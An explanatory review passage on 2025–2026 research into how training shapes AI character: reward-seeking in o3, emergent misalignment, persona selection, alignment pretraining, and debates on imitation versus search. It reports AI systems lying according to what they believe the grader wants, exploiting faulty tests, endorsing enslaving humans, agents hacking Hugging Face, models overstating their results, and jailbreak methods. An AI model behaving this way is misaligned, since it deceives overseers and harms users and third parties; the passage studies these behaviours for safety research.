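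The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying when it came to believe that the grader wanted honesty. It could evidently tell what honesty required, and whether it acted honestly depended largely on what it believed about the grader.

A late version might just be better at absorbing documents, so Højmark and colleagues also ran tests using harmless matters of programming style. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence tended to grow during the run relative to that of users or developers, while the balance among the other authorities changed much less. Getting better at absorbing documents should, by itself, have affected both. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had been trained to exploit faulty tests. Its behaviour shifted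 towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the numbers don't apply to the o3 that people used. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The two could behave very differently when nobody is grading them.

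Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps divided equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in only 10 steps, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simpler model, finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

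Variety should help other general habits in the same way, including careful reasoning and doing what the user asked. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these habits only where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, or where reward-seeking is easier to learn. Neither argument shows how often either condition holds in real training.

The o3 result may not apply to every model. The pseudonymous writer vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). This was one person's course project, and OpenAI's run was probably much larger and more varied, so both results could be right. Still, vigji's result suggests that RLVR doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

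Reinforcement learning can also reward good conduct directly. In 2026 OpenAI added a small amount of training for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to an ordinary post-training run. This training used realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure. The resulting model scored better on truthfulness and a range of other measures. A reward-seeking model might also improve on these measures if it recognised what was being tested. Giving the trained model false beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and his co-authors did with o3, would be a better test of whether it had become more honest or only better at recognising when honesty is rewarded.

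## Which kind of character the finished model resembles, 2025 to 2026

Marks and colleagues argue that a pretrained model can write in the voice of many characters, and that post-training selects one of them and adjusts it. If they are right, the best way to predict what an assistant will do is to ask what that character would do.

### The persona selection model

Post-training trains the model on conversations in which one speaker is the Assistant. At first the model's predictions about this speaker are rough, and the Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example is evidence that makes characters who would have given the trained answer more probable and others less probable. The calculation is the same as for the swindler's letter, except that here the evidence permanently changes the weights.

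The result is still a range of possible Assistants, and each conversation narrows it further. This would explain why a prompt containing many examples of the Assistant answering dangerous questions can get it to answer another, since a character who has answered that many would probably answer one more.

Marks and his co-authors don't claim that the character explains everything. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the notation for using software tools, and a model can fall out of character altogether. When a user asks some assistants to repeat a word like "company" many times, they eventually produce what looks like pretraining text.

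The model also has implications for training an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The assistant could learn to reply that it can't share them or that it doesn't have any. The second reply is a lie, and a character who tells it is more likely to tell others, so Marks and his co-authors recommend the first.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Jan Betley and colleagues published in early 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws that the user had not asked for. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model then gave dangerous advice and said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful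 aims or attitudes, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

The new model still refused most harmful requests, so training on insecure code had not simply removed GPT-4o's safety training. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure answers when the users' messages asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class.

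A made-up example shows why this fits the persona account. Suppose the model starts out 90% sure that the Assistant is a well-meaning expert, with a 9.9% chance that it is a careless programmer and a 0.1% chance that it is a saboteur. These characters put an unrequested flaw in 1%, 20% and 60% of their answers respectively. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Insecure answers seen | Expert | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
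|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 31% | 67% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 79% | 21% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so the same answers give almost no evidence of which character is writing.

One reader objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from programmers who are careless or in a hurry, so if the model had stayed friendly, the theory's defenders could have said it had become a careless programmer. Marks replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness. About a sixth of them add, for no reason, a command that lets anyone on the computer read and change a file. He also said that the model should be compared with the original model, and that malice had clearly increased.

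In the table, the saboteur becomes more probable than the careless programmer only because saboteurs add such flaws three times as often. If the two rates were equal, the careless programmer would stay 99 times as probable however many examples the model was trained on. To predict the result, someone would need to know roughly how often each kind of person writes such code.

Exact Bayesian updating would also predict a much stronger effect. After 6,000 examples, the probability of the saboteur character would be close to 1, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of the selected questions. Marks and his co-authors likewise think the evidence is too weak to treat training as purely Bayesian updating.

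Later experiments by Betley's group are harder to explain without some idea of who is writing. The group trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When told the year was 1984, it behaved like the evil Terminator from the first film, which takes place that year.

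The insecure-code results have at least two rival explanations. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that training made a model harmful in general more easily than it made one harmful on a single subject. The general solution fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable. That could be true even if the model represented no particular character.

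Asking for the bad behaviour during training is now called inoculation prompting, and Daniel Tan and colleagues offered an explanation of why it helps. If the model gives an insecure token a probability of 1% when nobody has asked for insecure code, the gradient on that token's score is −0.99. If the user has asked for it and the probability is 90%, the gradient is −0.1. The correction is about a tenth as large, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general. This explanation is hard to separate from the persona account, because an answer to which the model gave a low probability is often also strong evidence about who is writing.

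Betley (2026) has since suggested, in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, describing models in terms of the computations inside them that influence their actions, rather than in terms of whole characters. Each computation can gain or lose influence during training. In these terms, training on insecure code might strengthen a general tendency to harm the user without making the model resemble any one person.

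### A blazer, a panic and a secret goal

Assistants sometimes talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Marks and colleagues say this happens because the model builds the Assistant out of characters from pretraining, most of whom are people. The sugar answer is weak evidence, since articles on the subject so often say "our ancestors" that a model could copy the phrase without representing the speaker as human. The blazer is stronger evidence, because a question about delivery doesn't call for a description of clothes, and the model apparently supplied what a human shopkeeper might have said.

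Emotional language is also hard to explain by reward alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Training that rewards success should discourage such panic. But a person who was losing might well panic, and a model that draws on human characters might write what that person would say.

Some of the characters are not human. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. Claude wrote that the goal was making paperclips, then gave the user a normal, harmless answer. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. Because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, the test is very little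 evidence that Claude already had one. It is evidence about where a model gets a goal when the text requires one.

### The same features for villains and assistants

If post-training selects a character the model already knew, the model should represent the Assistant much as it represents other characters. Researchers can check this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work well on the post-trained model, so most features seem to keep their meaning.

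Some of these features also affect the Assistant's behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found features that were active when people in the training text were being sarcastic, secretive or flattering. When they artificially increased one of these features, the Assistant behaved the same way.

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The feature that controlled it most strongly was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this feature made the model more misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. This links the misalignment to pretraining text about villains more directly than conversations with the model could. It doesn't rule out Turner and his co-authors' explanation, since the general change that training makes so easily could be an increase in this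 feature.

Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing a model away from the Assistant's end made it respond as if it were not an AI. The models had the same direction before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human professionals. Emotional conversations could move a finished model away from the Assistant's usual position, and it then behaved less like the Assistant.

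Post-training adds some new features, including ones related to refusing requests and responding to false claims. In one study, these new features made up less than 1% of the total. That figure may be too low, because researchers can more easily recognise features that match familiar human concepts.

### Mistakes no person would make

Models also do things that no plausible character would do. Some models that were good at mathematics said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 privately worked out that it does, answered "No", then corrected itself and apologised. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

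Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better, but in either case the author is still writing a character. For Haiku, the researchers suggest that the model predicted that the Assistant would answer no to simple questions that might be tricks, also predicted that it would be right, and combined the two predictions badly.

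This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour only means that the model is bad at writing the character, almost nothing would count against the theory. The explanation does predict that such mistakes should become rarer as models become more capable. Strange behaviour that became more common with ability, or that consistently served some purpose, would be much harder to blame on bad writing.

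### A mask or a simulation

Even if an assistant always behaves like a character, something else could be choosing what the character does. People who fear this often draw a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. At the other extreme is the view that the network runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, like a computer's operating system or the laws of physics in janus's account of simulators. Any goals would then belong to the Assistant.

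There are also possibilities in between. If post-training rewards a model for keeping users in the conversation, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The switching would hold the user's attention even though no single character was trying to. Deception could arise in the same way. If the model has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could write as a character who knows and lies, or switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character is lying, so a test for a lying character might not detect the deception.

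Some evidence counts against a hidden agent that uses the Assistant for its own purposes. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might. A hidden agent would presumably still have its own purposes outside a conversation, and the researchers have mostly seen no sign of any.

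Other results are evidence against the view that the model is a perfectly neutral simulator. In one experiment, the user's message said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, with heads meaning calculating a dice probability and tails meaning helping to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences evidently affected what the model wrote as the user.

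An agent with its own preferences could explain this, but so could a simulator in which post-training slightly changed every character, not only the Assistant. Marks et al. don't think these observations settle the question.

They expect models to keep reusing characters as long as that is the easiest way to do well in training. They compare this to how evolution made wings, flippers and hands out of the same forelimb bones. But networks that start from random weights can learn to play superhuman chess purely by reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a human character. Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could produce more goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from one.

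Some critics think this has already begun. A comment on *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that imitating a clever character was the easiest way to get a capable model only until about GPT-4.5, after which reasoning models did better by other means. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* points out that enough reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less readable, which selecting among human characters should not do. Marks and his co-authors reply, from experience rather than measurement, that the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, although post-training grew a great deal that year.

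The character itself could also change until it no longer resembled anyone in the training text. One reader of their paper described a model that begins as an honest assistant and gradually learns a looser idea of honesty, because the stricter one gets in the way of finishing tasks. Knowing how honest people behave would then be less useful for predicting what the model did, even though no hidden agent was playing the character.

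### Pretraining on documents about AI

Post-training teaches a model very early that the Assistant is an AI. On the persona account, the model should then draw on what it has read about AI, much of which describes machines that lie to people or turn on them. If the account is right, changing what the model reads about AI should change the finished assistant.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a final stage called midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, software removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the collection, and replaced them with other web text. Two more were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, including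 news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's artificial documents showed AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. Articles and podcasts were the source of 2,671 dilemmas, and the artificial documents described situations like those. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

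| Pretraining text | Dilemmas with matching documents | Dilemmas without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

On average, the ordinary model only slightly preferred the good actions, since choosing at random would score 50%. On the matching dilemmas, training on the good documents cut the odds of a harmful choice to about an eighth, while training on the bad ones raised them by only about a quarter. This is stronger evidence that text can improve a model's choices than that it can worsen them.

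All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The effect of pretraining survived: with an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the matching dilemmas, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good documents. The conversations meant to teach safety were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests, not about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. The effect may have lasted partly because post-training gave the model little new evidence on those subjects.

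After post-training, the model that had read bad documents throughout pretraining chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that knowing more about bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with posts from 4chan. Timing seems to matter, though, because in an earlier version of the experiment, a model that read bad documents only in midtraining still chose harmful actions more often than the ordinary model after post-training (60% compared with 46%).

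Developers may not need to train a new model from scratch. When the good documents were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, with about a tenth as many artificial tokens, the rate after post-training was 15%, compared with 13% when the documents were included throughout.

The good documents seem to have made the models somewhat less capable. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were used throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. The model trained on them throughout had the largest falls, from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. Tice and his co-authors could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

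### Objections to the experiment

One reader suspected the effect was large because the documents closely resembled the questions. Each matching dilemma had about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and did the right thing. The good result on the textbook dilemmas weakens this explanation somewhat, but those were also two-option questions about AI safety. When the researchers instead used long stories about a good AI with an invented name, the improvement was smaller. They guessed that the stories contained about a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave.

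Another reader warned against removing text about AI, because a model trained without any text about AI cheating in training would have learned less about why people object to it. If the model later learned to cheat from faulty rewards, it might infer worse things about what kind of system it was. Tice and his co-authors also prefer adding good examples to removing bad ones. Many of their good documents describe the tempting option and explain why the AI rejects it.

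A more basic objection is that good documents could hide the early signs of a problem without solving it, because an AI may seek power only when it has a real chance of succeeding. The experiment can't rule this out because its models were too weak for long tasks and had no reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

The good documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on narrowly harmful examples. The earlier table suggests why. Even if pretraining had made the saboteur 100 times rarer at the start, it would have caught up with the careless programmer after about four more insecure answers, and later training can easily supply thousands.

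### Animal welfare and stories about good AI

Concern for animals is a useful test of whether documents can teach a specific value, because ordinary post-training covers it very little. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 artificial documents that linked being a helpful, honest AI with compassion for living things. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, without ever instructing the model to care about animals. A second copy of the model was trained on questions and compassionate answers instead.

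On 26 questions about the treatment of animals, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the copy trained on conversations scored 40%. The first copy also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents hadn't covered. But it had trained on 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million compared with 0.19 million), because training on conversations usually counts only the tokens in the answers. It might therefore have scored higher whatever form the text took. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and it may have given higher scores to language like its own.

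The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-following examples. By contrast, Tice and colleagues' models kept most of the benefit through millions of conversations. But even their late-stage version used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. Adding a small number of documents at the end may teach a model a value that doesn't persist through further training.

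Marks and colleagues write that Anthropic has used the method on its own models, training them on fiction and other descriptions of AI systems behaving admirably in a separate stage after pretraining. They think the method matters most for traits that human characters seldom have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working alongside many copies of oneself. They see the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude partly as a description of a new kind of character for post-training to bring out. They don't report how much difference this training made.

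### Human text or pressures that all agents share

A model could resemble people for reasons other than its training on human text. *Anthropomorphic vs Biological reasoning for thinking about human analogies for LLM behavior* (2026) separates two arguments that people often conflate. Under the anthropomorphic argument, models have a human trait because they were trained on human text. Under the biological one, models and living things share traits because both developed under something like reward or selection, which tends to produce certain traits in any organism. Traits of the second kind should also appear in animals, and perhaps even in cells.

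The essay classifies personas as anthropomorphic because they come from human characters, and emotions as biological because anything that pursues goals and learns about the world needs some way of changing its behaviour broadly when things go well or badly. It predicts that biological traits will hold up better across model sizes and training methods. These are proposals, not results. Gemini's panic could fit either category, since people write about panicking and an animal that is losing a fight also changes its behaviour.

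The two explanations also give competing accounts of a 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) writes that some agents planned while others carried out the plans, some argued or refused to cooperate, and others were persuaded to sacrifice themselves for the group. Goedecke argues that this would have been much less surprising to anyone who thought of the agents as broadly human-like than to someone who saw them as mere text predictors. The essay on biological reasoning cites the same incident as an example of swarm behaviour, which it describes as unlikely to have come from human text. Ants also divide their work and die for the colony, so those parts of the incident don't favour human text in particular, although arguing about whether to take part is more like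 people than like ants.

Readers of the persona selection paper had a similar disagreement about a language model trained on an alien civilisation's writing. One bet that it would have more in common with our language models than our models have with humans. Both would, for example, write whole programs in one pass without getting tired and start every conversation with no memory of the last. Another replied that much of what a model does depends on its data, and that the alien model would know as much chemistry as ours but have no idea what humans consider morally wrong.

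Experiments like those of Tice and colleagues could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could remove most descriptions of frustration from a model's pretraining text, then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that it often fails. If it still gave up early or acted rashly after repeated failures, the biological explanation would be more likely. If it carried on calmly while a model trained on ordinary text did not, the second model's frustration probably came from human writing.

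## Whether imitation can carry human values beyond human ability, 2025 to 2026

A model that writes as decent people would write should mostly behave decently. But developers also want AI that can do things no person has done, and Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) that they can't get both from imitation. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

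### Byrnes's dilemma

To run a new company for years or invent a new science, an AI would have to find a series of actions that it would almost never hit on by chance. Byrnes knows of only two methods that can find one. The first is imitation, and the second is consequentialist search, in which the AI chooses actions because it expects them to bring about a desired outcome, whether or not a person would take them.

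He thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitating people, and that because those people mostly aren't ruthless, the models aren't either. If the models keep working this way, he expects they will never go far beyond what people have written, so someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method that relies on search. If developers do take language models far beyond human knowledge, he thinks they will have to make the models rely on search too. In both cases he expects the superintelligence to be ruthless unless researchers first discover how to prevent that.

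Search makes harmless-sounding goals dangerous because it uses any means that works. If the goal is to make the user happy, drugging the user may score better than helping them. If the system loses points for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. People also search for ways to get what they want, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes credits this to inborn social instincts that nobody yet knows how to give an AI.

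Some readers doubted that imitation and the pursuit of a goal are the only two methods. One pointed out that people also learn constantly from surprises. That is a fair point about knowledge, but a system that understands the world better still needs a way to choose what to do.

### Learning how to keep learning

A perfect imitation of a scientist would make discoveries, so it isn't obvious why imitation should stop near the limits of human knowledge. In March 2026, Byrnes developed an answer that concerns continual learning, the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that most current models lack this ability.

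Suppose a model is trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spend a month studying an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks it would learn the mathematics and the usual beginners' mistakes, and could write like a student on the first day or the last. But it would not learn the process by which students learn well enough to develop a subject that nobody has written about.

Byrnes's reason is that such learning changes the learner's weights. Suppose one network watches another get better at an Atari game over a million training steps and learns to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights. To keep improving as the other network would, the imitator would have to reproduce millions of further weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but he doesn't believe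 a real one could.

Byrnes often illustrates the point with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. He imagines removing the whole subject and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions or take the subject further, though nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it. A student given the same books would spend weeks on them, and her brain would change as she read.

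Part of the difficulty is that a model has a fixed number of layers. Suppose it has 100 layers and needs ten of them to work out a new concept from ones it already understands. It can then work out at most ten new concepts that build on one another before it writes its next token. If understanding eigenvectors takes 30 such concepts, it can't get there in one pass.

Other researchers replied that the model could work out ten concepts, write a clear explanation of the tenth, and start the next pass from those notes. Byrnes answered that the explanation is only another page of the textbook, which already contained good explanations. He argued that the model reads its notes with the same weights, so it has to work out again what every unfamiliar word means. One researcher countered that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try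 another explanation when it fails to understand. He also doubted that automating AI research would require many wholly new concepts.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. In his example, nobody has invented linear algebra, and a long line of competent adults tries to, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would fail however good the notes were, because nobody would have time to understand them well enough to add anything. The comparison may underestimate models, which process text much faster than people and start with far more mathematical knowledge.

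Developers could avoid the problem by letting a model's weights change while it is in use. The coding company Cursor already updates its model from users' work as often as every five hours. Byrnes accepts that weight updates might produce real learning, but asks what would decide which new ideas to keep. He imagines millions of models sealed in a virtual world for centuries. He thinks their errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right to them. If they instead kept whatever worked, success at some goal would shape them, and what they had learned from people would influence them less and less.

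### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the more hopeful half of Byrnes's view. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate people extremely poorly, whereas training pushes an imitator to imitate well. They also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would still be dangerous.

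Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that the part making those decisions might seize the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends with the prediction. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it has no reason to plan for the outside world.

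In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a system that can imitate people making plans must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but compare this ability to a routine that receives a goal and a list of possible actions and returns a plan. The system uses the plan only to predict what the person would do, without carrying it out, and people's plans don't usually begin with taking over the world.

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor considering every explanation of its data might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings are broadcasting the data to it and will insert a deliberate error when it helps them. He claims only that the argument may be right. Cohen and Hutter answer that leaving out the beings always gives a simpler explanation of the same data.

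David Krueger suggested in 2019 that an imitator might learn "achieve this goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve it as a person would", because the first rule is simpler. But nobody in the training data ever took over the world first to make sure of achieving a goal, and Cohen and Hutter say that a system clever enough to do so could tell the two rules apart.

In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story, a model concludes that it is writing about an AI that takes over, and continues accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author wouldn't write a working plan.

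The last argument is adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A network might contain an agent with its own goals that predicts well during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network would also need a part that does the imitating, and the agent's only useful job would be to approve that part's output. Gradient descent could replace the agent with a part that always approves, and use the spare weights to predict better. They admit that this reply depends on how developers build the network.

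Their conclusion does not extend to reinforcement learning agents or other long-term planners, which they consider a serious extinction risk. This excludes much of what the leading labs now build. Their main argument also implies a limit on ability, because the further a model goes beyond what people do, the less reassuring it is that people don't take over the world. Until November 2026, for example, no human had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a system that produced a proof was doing something that no person in its training data had done.

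### Search that starts from a human-like model

Several readers of Byrnes's February essay suggested that if developers add search to a model that already thinks and writes much as people do, the model may pursue goals as a conscientious scientist or entrepreneur does. One of them thought it more than 50% likely that training in good character, both at the start and throughout later learning, would keep such a model decent, though he was less confident about superintelligence. He argued that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and that a model could likewise check whether each update to its weights fits its character.

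Byrnes expects the original character to fade. If each round of new learning replaces 10% of whatever determines the model's behaviour, only 0.5% of the original would remain after 50 rounds. But if developers devote 10% of every round to reinforcing the original character, its share would settle at 10% instead of falling to zero. Whether that is enough depends on how often the other 90% of each round rewards dishonesty.

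### Carlsmith on motives that need not be human

In a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an AI's motives must be very human-like to be safe. He shares the book's concern that current training methods will produce AI with strange motives, and he accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would leave a world with almost nothing people value. But he thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power, rather than one they would trust to run the future.

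That depends mainly on how the AI judges actions. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't lie today, even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks an AI could follow instructions the same way, by checking whether each action complies. The instructions might include a long-term aim, such as making money over ten years, along with limits on how to pursue it.

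Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This could be good enough, since two honest people may disagree about whether some far-fetched act counts as a lie and both still be trustworthy. Similarly, image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make but can still recognise cats in new pictures. Recognising a cat requires a less exact concept than designing the most cat-like image possible, and he thinks rejecting dishonest actions is more like recognising the cat.

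Search makes small errors in the concept matter more. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is dishonest but counts as schmonest. An AI that considers a single plan will almost never encounter one of these. If it compares 100,000 plans, it will encounter about ten, and if it takes the most profitable plan that counts as schmonest, it will probably choose one of the ten if dishonesty makes plans more profitable. Carlsmith discusses this kind of problem and notes that it would also affect an AI with perfectly human ideals, if enough routes to power were open to it. Part of his answer is to restrict what the AI can do.

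He also says that strange motives are harder to predict and that his argument doesn't cover AI that fakes good behaviour in training. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AI smarter than people. If developers have to, he wants them to use the AI's work to move quickly to something safer.

Carlsmith's argument weakens the link between search and ruthlessness only if training can produce a rule about actions. Byrnes worries that training instead produces a rule about getting caught. The late version of o3 looks more like what Byrnes fears, since it kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed its grader wanted. However, that version had received no safety training.

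### Mathematics beyond the training text

Early in 2026, Byrnes told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he would have been surprised by how much language models could already do. He no longer predicted that they would plateau, but he expected them to struggle more the further a task was from anything in their training data.

Later mathematical results make that limit harder to defend. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification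 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. In December, according to GeekRadar, another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

The training text can't have contained these answers, because nobody had them. How far the models went beyond human ideas is less clear. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that the proof took months of expert guidance and draws on most of the number theory of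 the last 50 years. Human guidance explains less of the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Byrnes could still argue that the models combined existing concepts rather than building a new field. Nobody can yet settle whether this is true of the Riemann proof, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas.

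Claude can also work for long periods with little help. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, and that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents checked and built on one another's work throughout. But the mathematics was already known, so this was a much easier test than the sealed world Byrnes imagines.

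None of these results shows that imitation alone can produce such discoveries. Reinforcement learning may have contributed a great deal, since a program can check a proof. Public accounts describe how people used the models but include little about how developers trained them. Discussing an earlier system that proved theorems with Lean, Byrnes objected that Lean's checker supplied a source of truth that human mathematicians had managed without for centuries. He could therefore attribute the new proofs to search.

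In that case, his argument implies that such models should be getting more ruthless. Joachim Breitner wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, at a time when some people worried that AI agents would exploit bugs in Lean instead of proving things. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless asked to. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because cheating would have been hard to get away with. The Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had failed (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). OpenAI's agents behaved much worse in 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face.

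### A failure to invent, and what would count against Byrnes

A result from October supports Byrnes's view of what models can't do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models could measure whether their ideas worked, so they didn't fail for lack of a way to check them. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. However, this was only one task, and a model might fail at it because it chose its experiments poorly, not because it has a permanent limit.

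The models also overstated their results in their reports. That is a fault, but human researchers do it too, so it is weak evidence that search had made the models ruthless.

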